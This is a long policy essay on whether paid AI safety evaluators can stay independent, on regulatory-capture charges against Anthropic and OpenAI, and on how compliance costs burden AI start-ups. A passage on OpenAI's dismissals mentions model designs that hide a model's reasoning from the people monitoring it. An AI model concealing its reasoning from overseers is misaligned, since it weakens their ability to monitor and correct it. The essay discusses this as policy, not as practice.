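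### Accenture's reported billion dollars

The American Conservative also claimed that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), however, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture described the purpose more broadly, as investment in AI safety. Neither company presented the sum as a fee, and neither announcement gave the size of the fee.

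According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the matter is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR, by contrast, planned to use its own funds.

Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract, but Faculty, its AI business, may depend on the money much more. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and still approved accounts that proved badly misleading.

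Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a public letter that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic conflicts with that standard. Anthropic's own criteria, as Clubic summarised them, exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's fee and its sales of Claude make it a weaker choice than METR by either standard.

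An auditor can take payment from the client without breaking the researchers' rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as auditors in established industries do. Apollo charges AI companies market rates, refuses payment that depends on results, and does not let staff work on companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract, which is what a pollution auditor in Gujarat stood to lose.

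### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also use its power over its employees to limit what an auditor learns. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, traced the dispute to the summer. Balesni had been urging AI companies not to adopt model designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. He discussed the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted for the investigation. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Meanwhile, Korbak was complaining inside OpenAI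 that METR would not get enough access, but the company's head of safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

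OpenAI says its investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI said it did not approve the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. It did not publish its evidence.

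The researchers say that they shared no confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denied leaking anything to The Information.

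Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle its secrets, and not to discuss the matter in public. But both sides agree that private messages to someone working for an auditor were part of the case against at least Korbak and Balesni. Employees who hear this may decide that talking to an auditor is risky. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to auditors.

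*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces the three researchers' recommendations. In them, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed auditors and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The following month, it limited whom Apollo may speak to. These limits make the rules clearer for employees, but give the company more control over what the auditor hears.

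### The record of resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners are in a much stronger position than METR, which is at Anthropic by agreement. Examiners work for the government or the Federal Reserve, the law requires banks to show them their records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. Even with those advantages, examiners sometimes became too close to the banks.

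After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the danger. In his 2009 report, Beim described staff who deferred to the banks, depended on them for information and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Teams sought agreement at every level, which delayed and softened their findings. One employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim based his account on interviews, so it shows how the problem arose but not how much it contributed to the crisis.

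A later dispute suggested that the problem persisted. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months in the job. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed denied that the finding had anything to do with her dismissal.

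After the crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a committee led from Washington more control over supervising the largest banks, so that the people who made the final decisions were not the ones who met the bankers every day. It now also moves senior examiners to another bank after a few years. Congress had already barred senior examiners from taking a job at a bank for one year after examining it, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve extended that ban to more of its staff.

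Distance from a bank seems to make examiners stricter. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, on a preset timetable. The banks could not choose who came, so any difference in ratings was probably due to the examiners. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

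This evidence against letting companies hire auditors' staff is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's evidence against letting them pay for their own audits. Bank examiners may even improve their job prospects by being strict, since banks value people who know what regulators look for. The same could be true of AI evaluators, but only a handful of companies could hire them for frontier work, so offending one would hurt their prospects more than offending one of thousands of banks would hurt an examiner's.

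### Remedies and what they leave

| Remedy | Dependence that it removes | Dependence that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company no longer chooses its auditor | Fees, if the company pays; access; future jobs |
| Pooled fees | One company can no longer cut the auditor's pay | The industry's control of the total budget; access; future jobs |
| Rotation | Long familiarity with one company | Choice of the next auditor; fees; access; future jobs |
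| Government licensing | A company can no longer hire an unqualified auditor | Choice among licensed auditors; fees; access; future jobs |
| Industry-funded standards body | One company's choice and payment of its auditor, if the body handles both | The industry's joint influence over the body; access; future jobs |

Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors, which the AI industry does not yet have. The organisations that evaluate Anthropic and OpenAI have different specialities, so SecureBio, for example, could not take over Goodfire's work. A developer would also have to admit an auditor whose security it had not checked itself. Developers could reasonably worry about this, because METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

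Pooled fees could start sooner. Each developer would pay into a fund, and someone independent of the developers would use it to hire auditors at set rates. An auditor would then lose nothing by criticising Anthropic. The payments would have to be compulsory, or a company could punish the auditors by leaving the fund. The rates would also have to cover the real cost of the work, since Gujarat's cheap audits were often worthless. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) instead proposed combining government and philanthropic money, so that no single source would have much influence. The industry would then no longer control the auditors' budget, though METR's history shows that donors can have ties to the companies too.

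Rotation helps against the slow growth of loyalty that Beim described, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, recommended that companies be required to change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, so rotation is probably best as an addition to other reforms. A developer could keep the same audit organisation and change some of its auditors each year.

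Amodei's proposed law would rely partly on licensed private testers. The government could revoke the licence of a careless or dishonest auditor, which gives auditors a reason not to soften their reports. American accounting has worked roughly this way since 2002, when Congress created a board that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine those auditors. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Licensed auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict, and they had little reason to fear losing their certificates because the regulator barely read their reports. A licensing agency for AI would need to repeat some of the auditors' checks itself.

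In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his plan in September. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers pay for that regulator, but no broker can replace it with a more lenient one, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules.

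An AI body without a similar supervisor would still depend on the industry as a whole. Its largest members could ask for easy tests, or for tests that suited their own models, and David Sacks, among others, has objected to the idea. The body would depend on the industry less if outsiders held most of its board seats and the law fixed its income. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models instead. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and each would have to show its unreleased models to its competitors.

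An auditor's independence is of little use if the company can ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments can turn into a "checkbox exercise" unless companies must correct the faults and someone is clearly responsible for ensuring they do. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. That requirement would stop a company from dismissing all its evaluators after a bad report, but the company could still replace one with another unless the law also took away its choice of evaluator.

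None of the five remedies stops a developer from hiring its auditors' staff. A one-year ban on such hires, like the Federal Reserve's, would be simple to write, but it might make evaluators even harder to recruit. Paying evaluators salaries closer to those at AI companies would make moving less attractive without restricting their careers.

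## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

A company that chooses and pays its auditor may get a lenient report. Critics of pacing argue more broadly that the rules themselves would serve Anthropic and OpenAI at everyone else's expense. But they use "regulatory capture" to mean several things, and evidence of one is not always evidence of another.

### How companies gain from regulation

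The classic account of regulatory capture is the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Only the state can forbid and compel, so industries ask it for subsidies, price controls, limits on substitute products and barriers against new rivals. They often prefer keeping rivals out to receiving cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

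Railroads used the same power against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

Regulation of this kind does not always favour the largest companies. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market.

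A company can even profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled one dominant company competing with many small ones. If a rule raises the small companies' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. Even without selling any more, the dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise is

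*r* / (1 + *d*/((1 − *s*)*f*))

where *r* is the increase in the small companies' cost of making one more unit, *s* is the dominant company's market share, and *d* and *f* measure how strongly buyers and small producers respond to price. Suppose *s* is 50%, *d* is 1 and *f* is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the small companies' costs then raises the price by $5, so the dominant company gains if complying costs it less than $5 a unit.

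One of their examples is a wage agreement covering a whole industry, which raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. Buyers usually lose from such schemes, but they may gain if a standard makes the product more valuable to them, as a safety rule might.

Businesses that gain from a regulation often have allies who support it on moral grounds. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they opposed drinking, while bootleggers liked them because they eliminated legal competition on Sundays. The two groups did not have to meet or share a motive. Similarly, an AI researcher worried about catastrophe could support the same bill as an investor who wants protection from competition.

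Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does, without any bribe or threat. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. For example, the New York Fed's bank supervisors deferred to the banks and depended on them for information.

Most of these mechanisms produce more regulation, but capture can also produce less. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. An AI company could benefit in the same way from a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

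### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss thought that people were much too quick to diagnose capture. They define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
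- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it be defined by the goals of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works less well for pacing, because no federal law yet specifies how much the country should slow progress for the sake of safety. A critic of pacing could instead propose a measure, such as whether a rule reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify higher prices and later products.

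A company's motive is weak evidence of capture, because almost every company would like weaker competitors. Carpenter and Moss compare the accusation of capture to a murder case in which witnesses saw the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The argument justifies investigating the son, but not convicting him.

Showing that a group benefits from a rule proves little either, because any rule leaves some people better off than others. Stigler nevertheless recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects, and his study of truck weight limits shows why this is difficult. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railroads carried goods over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a government that only wanted to protect its roads would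 do.

Proof of capture is not enough to justify scrapping a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Suppose a safety rule prevents $10 billion of harm and costs the public $2 billion. If companies' influence over the rule adds $3 billion to that cost, the public still gains $5 billion, and it makes sense to repair the rule. If their influence adds $9 billion, the public loses $1 billion and would be better off without the rule.

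### Meat inspection from 1891 to 1906

Critics of regulation often cite American meat inspection, and historians still disagree about it. In the 1870s and 1880s, three Chicago meatpackers, Armour, Swift and Morris, began slaughtering animals on a huge scale and sending the meat to other cities in refrigerated railway cars. Retail meat prices fell 6% to 8% a year between 1883 and 1889. Local butchers lost business and accused the packers of selling diseased meat. In 1889 the butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that meat from other states come from animals inspected before slaughter, which could have kept out meat from Chicago.

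The packers also lost sales abroad. Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how the packers changed their minds about inspection. At first they worried that asking for it would look like admitting their meat was unsafe. Then they realised that a government guarantee could win customers, and in 1884 a lobbyist for the packers proposed voluntary inspection of exports, which they would pay for. Congress did not adopt the idea, but it set up federal inspection in 1891.

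A stronger law followed in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified readers with its account of the Chicago plants. By then the packers supported inspection, and the dispute was largely about who should pay. According to Malone News, a newsletter that likens the episode to today's AI proposals, Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay, but they persuaded Congress to leave the cost with the Treasury.

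Newman argues that the 1906 law gave the largest companies the largest inspection subsidies, while its compliance costs drove smaller ones out of business. The historian Gabriel Kolko claimed in 1963 that the packers wanted both laws in order to create a cartel. Newman thinks they were mainly defending themselves, by turning their opponents' bills to their own advantage. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) likewise linked the 1891 law to small slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the packers. If so, the pressure for regulation came partly from less efficient companies that wanted protection from the industry's leaders.

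The packers lobbied and got much of what they wanted, which meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of action. Harm to the public is harder to show. Libecap found no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time of the 1891 law, in a passage quoted by Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*. But Newman acknowledges that the packers sold pork infected with trichinosis, a disease people can catch from undercooked meat, though he argues that consumers could easily avoid the risk by cooking it properly. He is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favours free markets, so his side of the argument has a political stake too. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode interpret the 1906 law as serving the public. The packers clearly shaped the laws, but that does not show that Americans would have been better off without inspection.

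### From a pledge to a law

A pledge such as the White House accord is not yet regulation, because it has no legal force and adds no costs for a start-up that did not sign. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers regulation "in law or application", so a pledge alone does not meet it, although an agreement between competitors may raise separate antitrust questions.

A voluntary pledge can lead to regulatory capture if its terms later become law. Legislators who know little about a technology ask people who know more, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. If those companies have already agreed on definitions, tests and auditors, Congress may copy them into law. A new company would then have to meet standards that suit its established rivals and that it had no part in writing.

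American oil policy developed in a similar way. A voluntary plan to limit imports came before the compulsory quotas, which Stigler said were costing the country $5 billion or more a year. This history does not show that every pledge becomes a bad law, but the White House accord could also lead to compulsory rules, since its signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their promises into law.

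A pledge may also help companies avoid stricter rules. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created a commission to supervise the railroads. Olney thought the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while doing very little, and would become friendlier to the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which writers on capture have long quoted, shows only what Olney expected the commission to do. An AI executive's private hopes for a regulator would likewise not show that the regulator fulfilled them.

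### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. Anthropic had been the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules could benefit everyone if they had thresholds to protect start-ups.

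Sacks made a more specific argument in August 2026, when the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the brokers' self-regulatory body. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discussed the plan that month. On the *All-In* podcast, Sacks called the plan a "Trojan horse" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). He expected voluntary standards to become compulsory and then to disadvantage open-weight models.

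His reasoning, which Freedom Bunker quoted at length, does not depend on anyone's motives. He considers the proposed body a government regulator, whatever its name, because it would report to the government and approve models before release. He expects that models would wait in a queue for approval, as drivers do at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and that China would pull ahead.

In mid-August, before Sacks made these remarks, Amodei had replied to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by defending Anthropic's approach and arguing that the effects of regulation depend on its content. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level.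 Sacks responded that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas he thinks it is too powerful to centralise. Kahn took Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about whether new AI companies could bear the cost of regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

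In September, Sacks proposed a test for regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead to slow down without government help, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also thought slowing down would be good business, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

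The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still be racing each other even if both were far ahead of everyone else. Sacks's argument is more persuasive about small delays, since a company with a comfortable lead can make them without losing it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is therefore some evidence against the charge by his standard.

Conservative and libertarian writers have added historical parallels. The American Conservative compared the plan to the railroads' campaign to make companies publish their prices, which would have exposed any cartel member that secretly offered discounts. The magazine argued that auditors could similarly expose AI companies that broke an agreement, and that a slowdown would let those companies cut training spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. This is good reason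 for suspicion, because an inspector who can verify a safety agreement can also verify a cartel. However, the plan's limits would ease as safeguards improve, a feature that a cartel would not need.

The magazine also described a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, to organise industries into trade associations that would keep prices high. The plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. An exemption for small companies therefore does not by itself clear Anthropic of the charge, since a cartel can leave out firms too small to threaten it.

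In Blaze Media (2026), James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center argued that large companies can influence common standards and absorb the costs more easily than new companies can. He also recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear that it would be used for fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, so the episode is a reason to ask for evidence when a company warns of danger, though a company can sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be mistaken.

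Among founders of smaller AI companies, Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the most direct complaint, that a few powerful companies would decide how fast everyone could develop AI. In a passage Alberto quoted, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar complaint about countries, writing that the plan would preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of the governance of AI. Both complaints are about who writes the rules, so treating small American companies fairly would not answer either of them. Any global agreement would need to let China help write its terms.

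### Fears of weak regulation

People who want stricter rules tend to worry about corrosive capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss. The interviews are evidence of what informed people believe, not a measure of the companies' influence, and they took place before the 2026 proposals. But they show that Sacks's version of capture is only one possibility, and not the one that most concerned these experts.

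Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use "AI safety" to resist oversight. For example, a firm might cite its own evaluations as a reason it needs no regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. All three apply to frontier AI, so the risk of capture is high, but this doesn't show that capture has happened.

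When Amodei called for a federal law in November, Sacks replied that Amodei's lobbyists had been pushing for something quite different, and called the regulatory capture obvious. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock made a similar complaint about the industry draft that Anthropic supported in October, which would have overridden certain state laws. If Bullock is right, the draft looks more like corrosive capture than a plan to burden start-ups with rules.

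None of the accusers has yet met all of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. They can show action, since Anthropic gave Public First Action, a political committee, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Malone News. They have not shown that the company intended to harm the public or weaker rivals. They also cannot show that a pacing law moved policy away from the public interest, because no such law exists. For now, their charge is a prediction that later evidence could confirm or refute.

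### Where the two explanations differ

Many of the facts that each side cites fit both explanations. Companies that wanted coordination would warn of danger, refuse to slow down alone, ask for rules that bind their rivals and welcome auditors, and so would companies that wanted protection. Anthropic and OpenAI could also profit from a slowdown that made everyone safer. The following observations are more useful because the two explanations predict different things:

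| What to observe | If the aim is coordination | If the aim is protection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the leaders | They accept limits that delay their own best models at real cost | They accept audits and paperwork, but no limit that slows them |
| Burden on weaker developers | Duties depend on how dangerous a model is | Duties also fall on developers too far behind to pose the danger |
| Lobbying | Their lobbyists support bills as strict as their public proposals | Their lobbyists weaken the limits on leaders and keep the burdens on rivals |
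| Control of auditors and tests | They let outsiders choose the auditors and write the tests | They keep control of both |
| Limits after safeguards improve | They support loosening the limits | They defend the limits after the danger has passed |

A delay counts as evidence of coordination only if the company could have gone ahead. If it was short of chips or had to fix a security fault anyway, it may have given up nothing by waiting.

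To work, a slowdown has to cover any start-up that reaches the frontier, because such a company could cause the same harm as Anthropic. Covering new companies is therefore not always a sign that the rules protect incumbents. Rules are suspicious when they impose heavy duties on a developer whose models are much weaker than those at the frontier.

The last prediction will take years to test. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because newcomers would have to pay too. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested this was why large textile companies stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust. Carpenter and Moss replied that the limits could also have lasted through inertia or public support, so an investigator would still need to find out what the companies had lobbied for.

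Lobbying can be tested much sooner. If someone takes up Bullock's proposal to draft the bill that Amodei described in November, Anthropic will have to support it, oppose it or ask for changes. The changes it asks for would show which limits it is willing to accept.

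## How compliance costs can protect large companies

A safety audit may be a fixed compliance cost, one that varies little with a firm's size, so that a start-up would pay nearly as much as Anthropic. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that a large company can easily absorb the price of an audit but a start-up cannot. It argued that legal liability would be preferable, which grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* made a similar case against compulsory audits, using the example of seven engineers in Miami or Austin trying to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

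Neither article estimated what the audits would cost. A company that can pay to train a frontier model might easily afford an audit bill that would ruin seven engineers.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If a rule costs *F* a year and a company's revenue is *R*, the burden is *F*/*R*. Suppose that audits, evaluations and legal advice cost every developer $20 million a year. This figure and the 10% profit margin in the last column are invented.

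| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $500 million | 4% | 40% |
| $100 million | 20% | 200% |

The smallest company would go from a profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million.

The largest company might even gain. Suppose it keeps 50 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to serve its customers. It would recover its $20 million compliance cost if the rule stopped a new rival from taking $40 million of its sales, or 0.2% of its revenue. Critics therefore have good reason to ask who would bear the cost of a rule that Anthropic supports.

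In Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs, a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for small companies to produce, and the market price rises. An audit with a fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a start-up that has paid for the audit has no reason to raise its prices. The large company gains only if the cost causes some rivals to leave the market or never enter it.

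Liability avoids this problem if damages grow in line with sales, since every company then pays about the same share of its revenue. But a start-up with $10 million in the bank cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains the start-up less than it restrains Anthropic. Liability may therefore be better than audits for competition but worse for safety. Amodei's November proposals would use both audits and liability.

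### When a fixed cost keeps a company out

Suppose investors will back a new developer if they expect its profits to exceed the cost of building its first competitive model. Five years of audits at $20 million a year would add $100 million to what the developer must earn, ignoring interest.

If the first model costs $20 million, a $100 million compliance cost means the company has to earn $120 million, six times as much. Many sensible businesses would not earn that much. If the first model costs $2 billion, the company has to earn $2.1 billion, an increase of 5%, so the rule deters only a company that expects to earn between $2 billion and $2.1 billion. An extra $100 million is unlikely to deter investors who cannot tell whether a frontier model will earn $1 billion or $5 billion.

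If audits cost only tens of millions of dollars, the fixed costs of compliance are a serious barrier to cheap AI products but a small one to frontier models.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting during a slowdown also costs companies money. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and can do nothing useful during a 90-day wait would lose $150 million, which is 7.5 times the hypothetical cost of a year's audits.

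Unlike a fixed cost, the cost of delay grows with a company's spending. A company that spends $1 billion a month would lose $3 billion in a three-month delay. A smaller company would also lose three months' spending, so its burden would be no heavier as a share of its budget.

The small company may still find the wait harder to survive. Suppose it has $600 million in the bank, no revenue, and ten months of work left before it can release its first product. If it spends $50 million a month, it would finish with $100 million left. A 90-day wait would bring its total spending to $650 million, so it would have to raise another $50 million from investors who had not yet seen a product.

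An established developer can support itself during a delay by selling its existing models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Customers also wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, according to the filing. Anthropic could therefore probably recover part of the cost of a delay by moving some of its research computers to paying customers, which a start-up without customers could not do.

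Large developers also have spending commitments that could make a slowdown costly for them. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and would owe the money even if a slowdown held back its sales. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. The American Conservative expected a slowdown to let the leading companies cut their spending, but contracts like these make quick cuts difficult.

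A company's loss also depends on what the rule forbids. During Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a developer could still sell its new model, and its researchers could keep working with older ones. The $150 million loss is therefore close to a worst case for that rule.

A queue for government approval, which David Sacks fears, would do more damage than the cost of audits because it would delay sales. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build and would earn $2.4 billion, spread evenly over the 12 months before a better one replaces it. If its developer has to wait three months to release it and rivals do not, the developer loses a quarter of those earnings. The remaining $1.8 billion would not cover the cost of building the model, so the developer would stay out of the market. It would still have entered if it had only had to spend $100 million on audits.

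If every rival also has to wait, a rival's better model arrives three months later too, so the developer keeps most of its earnings. A shared delay is a much smaller barrier than one that falls only on newcomers. Critics who worry about entry should therefore pay more attention to how fast an agency would approve a newcomer's model than to the price of its audit.

### What audits and evaluations might cost

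The most detailed public estimate of compliance costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. It estimates what the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would cost the developer of a large general-purpose model, and compares this with the total investment needed to build the model, including chips, other hardware, a year of staff pay and energy.

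| Cost per model | Model needing €61 million of investment | Model needing €2 billion of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.8 million | €1.4 million |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

These figures support both sides. The more expensive model needs 33 times as much investment but only 1.7 times as much spending on compliance, so the compliance cost is close to fixed, as critics say. But it is very small, even for the cheaper model.

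The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to show that compliance would be cheap. Its estimate deliberately used some high-cost assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. But it counted only work beyond the testing that the affected companies already did. A newcomer without a testing team would have to build one, so it would pay more than the estimate.

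The estimate is also out of date. The EU later changed the text whose costs The Future Society estimated, and nobody was then proposing to place auditors inside AI companies. Six such auditors, the number METR has at Anthropic, would cost roughly €2.5 million ($3 million) a year if each earned the highest salary in the study, about €425,000 for a researcher who attacks models to find their faults. The true cost would be higher because evaluators also need computing power and take up employees' time.

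Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) described these hidden costs in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* but did not estimate their size. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms of a review, employees have to give interviews, and lawyers may have to check what reviewers can see. Reviewers' fees usually rise with the time they spend, but some of the other costs do not depend on how much the review covers. Homewood and colleagues concluded that reviews might be too expensive for smaller AI companies. This conclusion weakens their own case, since they favour outside reviews and METR is among their employers. They suggested that companies could save money by starting with a narrower review, appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers, and finding problems themselves beforehand.

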